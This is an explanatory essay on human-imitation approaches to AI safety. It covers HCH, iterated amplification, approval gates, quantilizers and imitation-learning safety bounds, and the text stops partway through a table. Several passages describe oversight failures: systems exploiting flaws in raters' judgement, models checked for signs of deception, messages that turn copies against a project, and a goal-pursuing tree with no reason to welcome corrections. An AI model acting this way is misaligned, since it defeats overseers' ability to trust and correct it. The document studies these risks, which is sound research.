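# Human imitation in AI safety proposals: required bottleneck or optional resource

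## What does it mean to route an AI's reasoning through a model of human judgement?

In AI safety proposals based on human imitation, a developer trains a system to predict what a given person would say, do or approve of in a given situation, and uses those predictions to steer an AI. The predictor is a model of human judgement. Proposals differ in how much of the AI's work must go through this model. In some, a line of reasoning can affect the output only if the person would have reasoned that way too. In others, the AI can reason by any means available to it and consult the model when that seems useful. Generally, the more of the work that must go through the model, the easier it is to say what the system won't do, but the more of the person's limits the system inherits.

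### Demonstrations and rewards

An expert can teach a machine by demonstrating the task or by scoring the machine's attempts at it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) draws this distinction between imitation learning, which uses demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning formally. The expert supplies a set of records, typically pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is what the expert did in it. The expert's actions come from a policy π_e, which gives every possible action a probability in every situation. The learner has no direct access to π_e. For example, the records might show that a driver turned right at a certain crossroads, but not that the driver was 80% likely to do so. Training has to use many such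 records to produce a policy that approximates π_e. Some methods try to improve on the expert, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that the learner generally isn't meant to.

Reinforcement learning can go beyond what any person would do. The system tries different actions, often over thousands or millions of steps, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, many of whose proposals use human imitation, argued that imitation is more common than it looks. Object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, with reinforcement learning as the main exception. Christiano wrote this before large language models, whose training combines imitation and reinforcement learning. Christiano's point about how imitation fails has held up better. When scaled up, imitation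 may stop working, so developers replace it or add something to it. In contrast, reinforcement learning can keep raising the score after the person giving it can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

### When the overseer knows less than the system

The overseer is the person, alone or with AI assistants, whose judgement a system imitates or answers to. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, posted on Arbital, argues that to evaluate an AI's choice well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, and nothing more. In its example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. If neither the AI nor the overseer can tell where the diamond is, the overseer's ignorance does no harm, but if the AI has worked it out and the overseer hasn't, the overseer may well reward the AI for choosing the wrong box.

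Overseers are increasingly in that position. Oversight still depends on human judgement, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), while AI outputs are getting longer, more complex and more strategically optimised. People judging them under time pressure make mistakes, and training then builds those mistakes into the system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) that act faster than anyone can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

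An extreme case came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Mathematicians accept it because the code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This left people and their institutions with much less to do. The checks also covered whether the code stated the right hypothesis, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

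Most questions that matter to people can't be settled by a proof checker like Lean. For those, researchers are looking for methods of scalable oversight, which would let a limited overseer steer a more capable system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires such a method to stay reliable even when the overseer can't reproduce the reasoning under review. There are laboratory results, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

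If an AI system imitates its overseer, doing only what the overseer would have done, the overseer has far fewer problems to catch.

### The copycat

In the simplest version, the "copycat" that Christiano describes in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI predicts what its user would do in its place and then does it.

The AI may be a robot arm or a trading program, so Christiano explains "in its situation" by picturing the user operating the AI by remote control. The user pursues their own interests as usual, but everything they send out has the same format as the AI's outputs. The user may also know things that the AI's sensors don't pick up, which only makes the prediction harder, because the AI must predict the user's behaviour from the sensor readings it has.

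Many tasks are beyond a person controlling a robot by hand, so Christiano suggests that the AI imitate a person who already has help from a simpler AI. Iterated amplification, a training scheme that repeats this step many times, grows out of the same idea. The predictor can also use ordinary AI techniques as tools, which addresses the worry that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problems that person is solving. For example, running a planning algorithm may help it predict which plan someone will follow.

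The safety claim is that a copycat, in Christiano's phrase, "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't scheme to take over the world unless you would in its place. Much of the appeal is that users can follow the argument without a theory of machine motivation, as long as they have a fair idea of how they themselves behave. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar, more recent claim, that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

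As stated, the claim applies to a perfect imitator. Christiano ultimately considered the approach seriously flawed because real systems can't match a person exactly. The claim also covers only what the imitator does, not how it produces that behavior.

Christiano later placed imitation in a wider family. The post on "act-based" agents, also on Arbital, lists three kinds:

- Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of.
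- Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take.
- Narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer them to take.

All of these agents act on what the user wants in the short term as a means to other things, and leave the user's ultimate goals to the user. Christiano thinks this makes them tolerant of error. Even a very crude model of people is enough to guess that the user wouldn't approve of, take or prefer an action that kills them. But all of these agents have only as much foresight as the user. Christiano hopes that, with help from AI, the user can nearly keep up, perhaps taking days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds.

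### Where human judgement can stand

Christiano's list sorts agents by what they predict about the user. Whether that prediction is a required bottleneck or an optional resource depends more on where in its work the system uses it.

An AI system can use human judgement in three ways. With a required bottleneck, human judgement comes in at every step of thought, and no reasoning can affect the output unless it passes through a model of that judgement. With an approval gate, the system reasons freely, and human judgement scores or accepts each action or answer it produces. With an optional resource, the system reasons in its own way and may consult a person, or a model of one, when it chooses.

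A human model can be a required bottleneck, an approval gate or an optional resource, depending on what the system can still do without it. If it is a required bottleneck, the system can't reach a conclusion or act on one. If it is an approval gate, the system can reach a conclusion but can't act on it. If it is an optional resource, the system can do both, perhaps less well.

For example, the council of a river town that floods every few years might ask an AI to plan its flood defences. The human model would predict the judgement of the council's chief engineer, who has lived in the town for thirty years.

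Under a required bottleneck, every step of the reasoning goes through the human model, and without it the council would get no plan. The model receives the brief and predicts the engineer's first move, such as pulling the river-gauge records for past floods. It then predicts what the engineer would notice in the records, what the engineer would write down next, and so on for hundreds of steps, until it has produced a drawing of a wall and two pumping stations. Every line of the working is one the engineer might have written. A pattern in the records can shape the plan only if the engineer would have spotted it or thought to run a program that finds it.

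With an approval gate, the AI builds its own simulation of the river, tries a hundred thousand layouts and chooses an unusual one, a low wall with a gap that lets floodwater into a sports ground before it reaches the houses. The human model receives only the finished plan and whatever case the AI attaches to it, not the rejected layouts or the real reason the search favoured the gap. The plan passes if the engineer would accept it. The gate can therefore let through a clever plan that the engineer would never have thought of, but also one that only looks clever. Without the human model, the AI would still produce the plan, but it would go unused.

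Now suppose the AI may also place the orders itself, and has the human model only as a resource. It runs the same search. The simulation can't settle whether residents would put up with losing the riverside path for two years, so the AI uses the human model to predict what the engineer would expect, and weighs that prediction with other considerations. The human model receives one question about the path and nothing about the gap. If the AI hadn't asked, the human model would have received nothing. The town would still get its wall without the human model, though residents might object more.

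### Gates and requests in use today

Ordinary software already uses approval gates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic handed most of that job to an automated check. Users were approving 97% of the prompts. An outside vendor also ran a study for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

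That check is not a model of human judgement in the strict sense, because a faithful model of those testers would have approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, as they did. Anyone building a gate out of predicted approval has to specify whether it predicts what a person would approve fifty prompts into a session or what the same person would approve with time to look. Where the gate is placed seems to matter too. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans it proposed.

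Judgement on request is just as familiar. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer the user a choice of approaches. Claude Code consults a real person rather than a model of one, but the system still decides when to ask, and Anthropic concedes that it may not be picking the right moments. The study also gives a reason why developers drift towards consulting human judgement only on request. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex, and one likely explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply.

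### A scale with few pure cases

"Required bottleneck" and "optional resource" are descriptive labels that most researchers in this area don't use. These researchers argue for or against particular designs, which lie on a scale between the two.

Christiano's post on act-based agents suggests why, using the example of a machine choosing a chess move. A person can have preferences about the move itself, its consequences (not losing the bishop), winning the game, or what winning would lead to. They can also have preferences about the individual steps of thinking that produce the move. Christiano admits to not knowing where along this range the important differences fall. An approval gate can be placed anywhere along it. A gate on the whole flood plan leaves the AI nearly free, while a gate on each line of its working comes close to a bottleneck. An optional resource can also become a gate for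 some actions, if someone adds a rule that the AI must ask before doing anything irreversible.

The copycat counts as a bottleneck by the removal test, since nothing is left without the predictor. But even here, the computation that produces a human-like action needn't resemble human thought, because Christiano lets the predictor run a planning algorithm internally. Designs meant to make the thinking itself human have to apply the model to much smaller pieces of work, as in HCH, an idealised tree of copies of one person who pass sub-questions to one another.

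The removal test also has to specify when the model of human judgement is removed, because the answer can differ between training and the finished product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, commonly used to finish training a language model, developers typically train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If the reward model is deleted after this training, the language model runs exactly as before, which makes human judgement look optional, but if it is deleted before the language model is trained on it, there is no score to train on.

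## How would an AI that thinks only by imitating people work?

One way to keep an AI's thinking human throughout is to split the work into pieces that a person could do in a few minutes and have a model of that person do every piece. The purest version of this idea is HCH, which Christiano proposed in 2016. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the design.

### A person who can consult themselves

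Imagine a person with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as the same person would if they, too, had the machine to consult. The person can therefore put a question to a copy of themselves, who can put questions to further copies, and so on without end. If H(Q, M) is the answer that person H gives to question Q with machine M at hand, HCH is the machine for which

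HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. No computer could run an endless tree, but a finite one works in much the same way. The copies at the bottom answer alone, and each copy above them can consult the level below.

Suppose the river town's council asks how high its flood wall should be beside the school. The chief engineer has fifteen minutes and writes four smaller questions: how high the river rose in the worst flood on record, how much higher it might rise in fifty years, how far the ground there would sink under a wall, and what each extra half metre would cost. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the engineer, who sees only that question, also has fifteen minutes and can send out four more. Each copy returns an answer to whoever asked the question, and the first engineer uses the four answers to choose a height.

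In HCH, an idea can appear in the answer only if some copy of the engineer would have written it down, so human imitation is a required bottleneck in the strictest sense. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had many problems.

A developer could use a prediction algorithm instead of exact copies of the person. At each point in the tree, the algorithm predicts what the person would say after consulting the algorithm's other predictions. This system can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable.

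### How large the tree gets

If everyone above the bottom level asks four sub-questions, a tree with d levels below the top holds 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^d people, which comes to (4^(d+1) − 1)/3. In the table, each person works for fifteen minutes. The elapsed time assumes that all the copies on a level work at the same time. The last column assumes that each person gets their piece right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

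| Levels below the top | People | Hours of work | Elapsed time | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | about 21 | 1 hour | about 92% |
| 6 | 5,461 | about 1,365 | 1 hour 45 minutes | about 0.4% |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | about 350,000 | 2 hours 45 minutes | practically nil |

One engineer working full time would need about 175 years to match the hours worked by the ten-level tree. This is the main reason to expect more from the tree than from the engineer. But the tree is only loosely comparable to a person who thinks for 175 years, because each copy thinks for at most fifteen minutes. Whatever one copy works out has to fit into an answer that another copy can read and use, which may prevent the tree from making some discoveries.

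### Training one model to replace the tree

Nobody would want to run 1.4 million copies for every question. Iterated amplification trains a single model to give the tree's answer directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the method as a loop:

1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question, which the current model answers. After a fixed number of sub-questions the person writes a final answer. The developers record every step.
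2. From these records, the developers train a second model to predict the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions to ask and what to answer at the end.
3. This "human predictor" takes the person's place and, with the help of copies of the current model, answers many more questions.
4. The developers train the current model to give those answers straight away, without asking any sub-questions.

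The improved model then becomes the helper, and the loop repeats, though in practice all four steps run at the same time. The human predictor has a much smaller job than the model because it only splits questions and combines answers, so it needs far fewer examples of human work.

The loop is easiest to understand if we assume every imitation is perfect. At first the model knows nothing and its sub-answers are useless, so the first round produces an imitation of the engineer working alone. In the second round the engineer has four helpers, each as good as one engineer, and the new model imitates a group of five. The third round gives a group of 21, the fourth gives the tree of 85, and the eleventh gives the tree of 1,398,101. Even in the eleventh round, a training example takes only fifteen minutes of one person's time and four calls to the model.

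This is how the model could overtake the person it learned from, although every step it copied was ordinary human work. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the group is still a better teacher than the model was, and the next round can build on the gain. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the conflicting interests that slow down human organisations.

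AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, learned in a similar way. It used its current network to search ahead through possible moves, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. But the rules of Go determine who wins, and no such rules exist for decisions about flood walls. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is what the person does with the sub-answers, including the value judgements they make when weighing cost against risk.

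### What the experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find where an item would be after, say, 40 shuffles. That question can be split into two: where the item goes after 20 shuffles, and where an item in that place goes after another 20. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and tracing chains of assignments in a simple program.

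The model learned all five nearly as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. With amplification, the teacher provided between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while direct training required tens of millions of correct answers.

These experiments show that the loop can be stable and that a model can learn to do far more than its teacher could unaided. But the teacher was a short program rather than a person, so they are no evidence that people can split up the problems they care about. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and base their case for real problems on a worked example, which compares two designs for a public transport system, and on the fact that organisations often do better than their members.

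It matters more for the idea of a bottleneck that the trained model doesn't keep the tree. The developers use the decomposition to produce training answers, one level at a time, and then discard it. The model only has to match those answers, so it may learn to solve the problem in a completely different way, including by shortcuts that take in the whole problem at once. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But it means that iterated amplification guarantees human reasoning only in the answers the model learns from, whereas in HCH every thought is one the engineer could have had.

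How far the match can be trusted depends on the training. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) notes that training reaches HCH exactly only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Because real training falls short of this, Hubinger suggests that each time the loop moves on to a new target, a person use the previous model to help inspect the new one for signs of deception. Together, the person and the previous model are at least as strong as the system that the new model learned to imitate, but they may be weaker than the new model itself if it has found a more efficient way to do the same work.

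### Catching mistakes

For the ten-level tree, the chance that all 1.4 million people get their piece right has more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. On average, about 1,400 of them make a mistake. To match the small tree's 92%, each person could make only about one mistake in 16 million pieces of work.

Many mistakes, such as a slightly wrong price for concrete, would do no harm, but errors can build up. In the shuffling problem, the person-and-helpers system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level down, because each correct answer required several correct sub-answers. Some decompositions included checks. To find the first step on a shortest path, for example, the program took two candidates, threw out any that wasn't next to the starting point, and used a sub-question to find which of the others was closer to the goal.

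Christiano's more general remedy is to give each piece of work to three copies, who discuss it, each propose an answer, and then vote. In the simplest case, where each piece has one right answer and the copies err independently, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a million. The ten-level tree would still contain about four errors on average, with only a 1.5% chance of none. A majority of five is wrong about once in 100 million, which raises the chance of no errors to about 99% but takes five times the work of using one copy.

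Real questions may have several acceptable answers, so the copies have to agree on one, and arguing over it leaves them less time to work on the problem. Each round of amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable, while each round of voting makes it more reliable but less capable. The plan works only if the two together increase both capability and reliability. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain.

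Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that every copy would make. Christiano points out in *Universality and Security Amplification* that if a clever argument can persuade one copy of the engineer to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

### Showing each person less

Christiano uses the term "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. An attack could arrive in the original question, or a copy could come across one by chance. It could then spread, because a copy that has turned against the project can write answers designed to turn other copies against it too.

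The proposed defence is low-bandwidth oversight, in which each copy reads only inputs from a fixed set small enough for the developers to check in advance. A copy may pass larger pieces of information to other copies without looking at them. In high-bandwidth oversight, each copy reads as much of the material as it has time for, as the engineer did above.

The argument that a group can be harder to attack than its members uses a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagines a person picking questions at random by any method that isn't actively malicious, and writes µ(Q) for the probability that question Q comes up. The complexity of Q is then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rarer questions count as more complex. If the simplest pieces the group must handle are less complex than the simplest attack on one person, the group can break any dangerous question into pieces that are all safe. The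 group is then harder to attack than its members, and a group made of such groups is harder still.

For this to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the question they came from. A piece is usually simpler if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in asking what caused the Great Depression or what followed from the Spanish flu. If a question has 16 sub-questions, Christiano calculates that each has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent question, so that somebody who saw only the sub-question would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Christiano was sure this measure of complexity wasn't the right one, and hoped for a better one.

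The developers could test the safety of simple questions by brute force. Someone working full time and writing a question every 30 seconds would write about 200,000 a year, so ten people would write two million. If they deliberately looked for dangerous questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random. Christiano therefore thought it practical to check whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know at what number between them attacks would begin to appear.

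These inputs are very small. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases, and even 10³⁰ possible inputs allow only seven or eight words. A copy who can read so little can't use any skill that depends on seeing the whole task at once. Christiano's example is translation. Good translators usually can't explain how they do it, so they can't split the job into parts. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may not know French at all and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano hoped that it could still learn to use outside help safely, including human translators.

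The version of the tree that is easiest to defend against attack also least resembles a person thinking, which weakens the reason for using a human model. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, the developers could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with the list. The system's intelligence would then have to come from how it combines the entries, and people would have to work out that method explicitly beforehand. The engineer's thirty years in the town, which made the engineer worth imitating, would contribute little. Hubinger doubts that low-bandwidth oversight can accomplish very much.

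### Copying an answer or earning approval

The last step of the training loop can take two forms. In imitative amplification, the new model learns to give the answer that the assisted person gave. In approval-based amplification, the new model proposes an answer, the assisted person scores it, and the model is trained to give answers that score well. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected many important applications to rely on scores.

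In a separate 2020 post, Hubinger argued for imitation by asking what a model would be like if it did perfectly in training. A training objective passes this test if every such model is at least trying to do what people want. With imitation, the perfect model is HCH, a tree of people whom the developers can choose and instruct. The perfect model is harder to describe when training uses approval. Each person in the tree then consults models that have learned to please people, and Hubinger thinks it extremely likely that such models could exploit flaws in human judgement. The scorers could write their own answer first and then rate the model's by how close it comes, but seeing the model's answer could still change how they rate it.

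In the comments, the researcher William Saunders objected that the people in the tree can bring the same danger back. Imitation does not stop a copy of the engineer from writing a program that generates a million flood plans and keeps the one that another copy rates highest. A model trained by imitation would reproduce this search, and the winning plan might be one that exploits a flaw in the rater's judgement. The developers could tell people not to run such searches, but they would then have to define a safe, limited search, and the system would still have to solve hard problems without the forbidden kind.

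Hubinger replied that if the instructions rule out dangerous searches, HCH loses some ability but the safety claim still holds. Another commenter pointed out that by this standard HCH is trivially safe, because the developers could tell everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the point and settled on the narrower claim that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe.

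The narrower claim seems right, and Saunders partly agreed, preferring imitation wherever a problem can be split up without such a search. Imitation preserves restraint. If a careful engineer stops after looking at twenty plans, a model that imitates the engineer will also stop at twenty, while training on approval keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores highest. But imitation can't supply restraint that the people in the tree lack. Saunders suspected that many problems would need the search anyway, such as finding better ways to split up questions than people already use.

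Imitation also has a practical weakness, which one commenter gave as a reason Christiano came to favour approval. After enough rounds, the person with helpers may be far more capable than the new model could become. A small model that tries to copy a much better player's moves may make moves that look similar but lose. Scores let it look instead for the best answer within its own ability, which could work better.

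### Good parts and bad wholes

Hubinger's argument relies on HCH being "just a bunch of humans". Another commenter replied that human society is also just a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent person would decide to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already pressed this objection against Christiano. In conversation, Christiano had described a system of people who each exist for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives fluent replies. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order. Yudkowsky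 argued that people can similarly be thoroughly good and still have no good influence on a computation that none of them understands.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires a solid understanding of calculus. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. If the tree still invents the method, the understanding must lie in the pattern of messages, because no copy has it. Then no copy can tell whether the tree is using the method for good or harmful purposes.

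Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because something in it is pushing hard towards the wrong result. The plan is to start with weak agents in which nothing pushes that way, combine them without adding anything that does, and repeat. Christiano said it had never relied on good parts making a good whole. Yudkowsky answered that a large enough tree of agents might amount to a search for whatever makes its members report approval. Christiano agreed that this would put everyone "back to square one".

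By then Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on the logic but disagreed about whether people can split hard intellectual work into small pieces without a dangerous search arising somewhere in the process. Christiano believed they probably can, and wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. Yudkowsky granted that exact copies of a decent person would avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, and that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. He had doubts about copies that live for only a day or aren't exact.

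Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* contains a good illustration of Yudkowsky's point. It describes a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour would best satisfy the answer. In the river town, one copy of the engineer would list what the council cares about, and another would look for the plan that scores best on the list. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they make a system that pursues a rough list of goals as if it were complete, and that has no reason to welcome the council's corrections. Christiano concluded that the people in the tree can't avoid this just by being sensible. They need to know which kinds of search cause trouble, and Christiano expected things to go well mainly because researchers would make progress on a theory of this.

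## What safety can be proved for an AI held close to human behaviour?

Researchers still argue about whether a tree of people would stay safe. They have proved results about a narrower question, which is how likely a harmful act can become when a machine acts in place of a person who would almost never do it. The answer depends on how the machine's behaviour is tied to the person's. The machine might imitate the person, pick from the better half or the best hundredth of what the person might do, or try to maximize a score with a penalty for acting differently from the person.

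### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An imitator's mistakes tend to compound. A learner may copy a driver well on familiar roads, but one wrong turn takes it to a road the driver never used, where it is more likely to go wrong again. If the learner errs at a rate of ε per step in situations the driver would reach, the standard bound on its expected mistakes over a T-step journey of its own grows with T²ε rather than Tε. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.01%, T²ε is one mistake and Tε is a hundredth of one. Earlier proofs also let the learner start afresh after each attempt, which assumes that no mistake does permanent damage.

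Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their learner acts in a world that never restarts, with the human demonstrator on call throughout. It works like this:

1. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Models that predict the demonstrator's real choices well gain weight.
2. It draws up a shortlist, going down from the heaviest model. A model makes the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. A smaller α gives a longer shortlist and a more cautious learner.
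3. For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the learner runs the river town's pumps in place of the chief engineer, and two models are on the shortlist. One gives a 90% chance that the engineer would start the pumps now and a 10% chance of waiting. The other gives 60% and 40%. The learner starts the pumps with probability 60%, waits with probability 10%, and asks the engineer the remaining 30% of the time.

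The learner is safe because it takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it. As long as the true model of the engineer is on the shortlist, the learner never takes an action on its own more often than the engineer would. When it asks for help, which happens with probability θ, the engineer acts as usual, so any action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be with the engineer in charge. These factors multiply over a long run. If θ stayed at 1% for 1,000 steps, a given sequence of events could become up to about 21,000 times as likely. At 0.1%, it could become up to about 2.7 times as likely.

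The learner's questions therefore have to become rarer over time, and Cohen and colleagues proved that they do, although the learner may never stop asking. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model.

Their main theorem, "Preserving Unlikeliness", concerns an event that would have had probability p if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. It puts an upper limit on the event's probability when the learner acts, and the limit shrinks to zero as p does. The theorem requires that the true model is on the original list, that α is smaller than w, and that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on whether the learner or the demonstrator chose an action. The limit applies while the true model stays on the shortlist, and the chance that the model ever drops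 off is at most α/w.

In the paper's toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Twelve unknown preferences, each with three possible values, give 531,441 models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow their tastes. The learner was run 20 times for 32,768 steps each, of which roughly 12,300 were requests from clients. It asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

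The theorem guarantees far less than the toy example suggests. With the example's α (10⁻¹⁴) and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although a learner that asked at every step would reach only 32,768. The limit on harmful events is also loose. Once an event is very rare, reducing its probability from one in N to one in N² lowers the limit only about eightfold. The result is therefore best read as a proof that such an imitator can exist. The low number of questions in the toy example is a hint that real performance could be much better than the proof guarantees. Cohen and colleagues also concede that in many real settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly, and they have no general advice on how to set α.

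### Choosing from the better part of what a person might do

An AI that imitates a person is no more useful than that person. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design called a quantilizer, which can do better while keeping a bound on harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the distribution of actions a person might take. It ranks those actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

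For example, a quantilizer could choose from 10,000 flood plans that the town's engineer might draw up, with more likely plans appearing more often. With q = 0.01, it ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best 100. With q = 1, it imitates the engineer, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring plan the engineer could conceivably produce.

The bound takes two lines to derive. Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer squeezes all of its probability into a fraction q of the base policy, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely, and Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

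Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Nobody has to know the cost function c for this bound to hold, so it covers harms the designers never thought of. Taylor also proved that, among policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

If the engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster with each action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. That may be acceptable for one action. Over 10,000 separately chosen actions, the limits add up to 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any safety. Even if the chances were independent, the chance of at least one disaster could be 63%.

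The problem gets worse if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the engineer has a 1% chance of taking each. The engineer would cause the disaster once in a million attempts on average, but a quantilizer that chooses each action separately with q = 0.01 could cause it every time if all three actions score well. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the design's known weaknesses.

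The obvious fix is to quantilize once over the whole plan, so that the 1/q limit applies to the plan as a whole, but this gives up some of the benefit. Suppose a plan has two decisions, and the base policy's options for each score anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, for an average total of 1. Choosing from the top eighth of options for each decision raises the average total to 1.88, but can make a harmful pair of choices 64 times as likely. Choosing from the top eighth of pairs limits that factor to 8, but raises the average total only to 1.67. With hundreds of decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top eighth of whole plans would do only slightly better per decision than the person.

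A quantilizer is easy to approximate if the base policy is easy to sample from. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions from the base policy and keeping the best. This can't make any action more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the best of 100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits an action's real value into the score the designers wrote down and a remainder they left out. The cost bound relies on an unstated assumption that this remainder can only do harm. Under that assumption, the quantilizer's average real value is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the average loss from the remainder when people act. If k is 2 points and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's average loss from the remainder could reach 200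 points, so quantilizing is worth the risk only if it raises the score by more than that.

If the remainder can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only pure imitation keeps its guarantee, and every quantilizer with q below 1 loses it. Ordinary human actions may carry large hidden benefits that make up for their hidden risks, and a quantilizer could multiply the risks while losing the benefits. The post *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general autonomous task, where an action's effects can spread without limit, should be modelled with a remainder of this kind. The 1/q bound on costs still holds for such a task, but it doesn't show whether the quantilizer does more good than harm.

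Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, so the system trained to maximise points leaned forward and fell over. Maximising the score failed in all three games, and quantilizers did better each time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did clearly better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theorem offered a guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, and the proof doesn't cover the networks' errors.

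### A limit on average departure

Developers of language models have more often used a softer limit, based on KL divergence. For a system with policy π and a base policy β,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)).

This is how much evidence, in nats, an observer would gain on average that π was acting rather than β. The developers can cap this quantity or subtract a penalty from the system's reward for each nat.

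A seemingly strict limit on KL divergence from the base policy can still permit a disaster. An event that happens once in a million runs of the base policy can be made certain by keeping only the runs in which it happens and multiplying their probabilities by a million. Every logarithm in the KL sum is then ln(1,000,000), so the divergence is about 13.8 nats, which is within a limit of 14 nats for an entire episode. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes only 20.7 nats.

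A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q), so the two kinds of limit are easy to compare. The table gives the highest probability an event can reach if its probability under the base policy is one in a million.

| KL from the base policy | With only a KL limit | With a quantilizer of the same KL |
|---|---|---|
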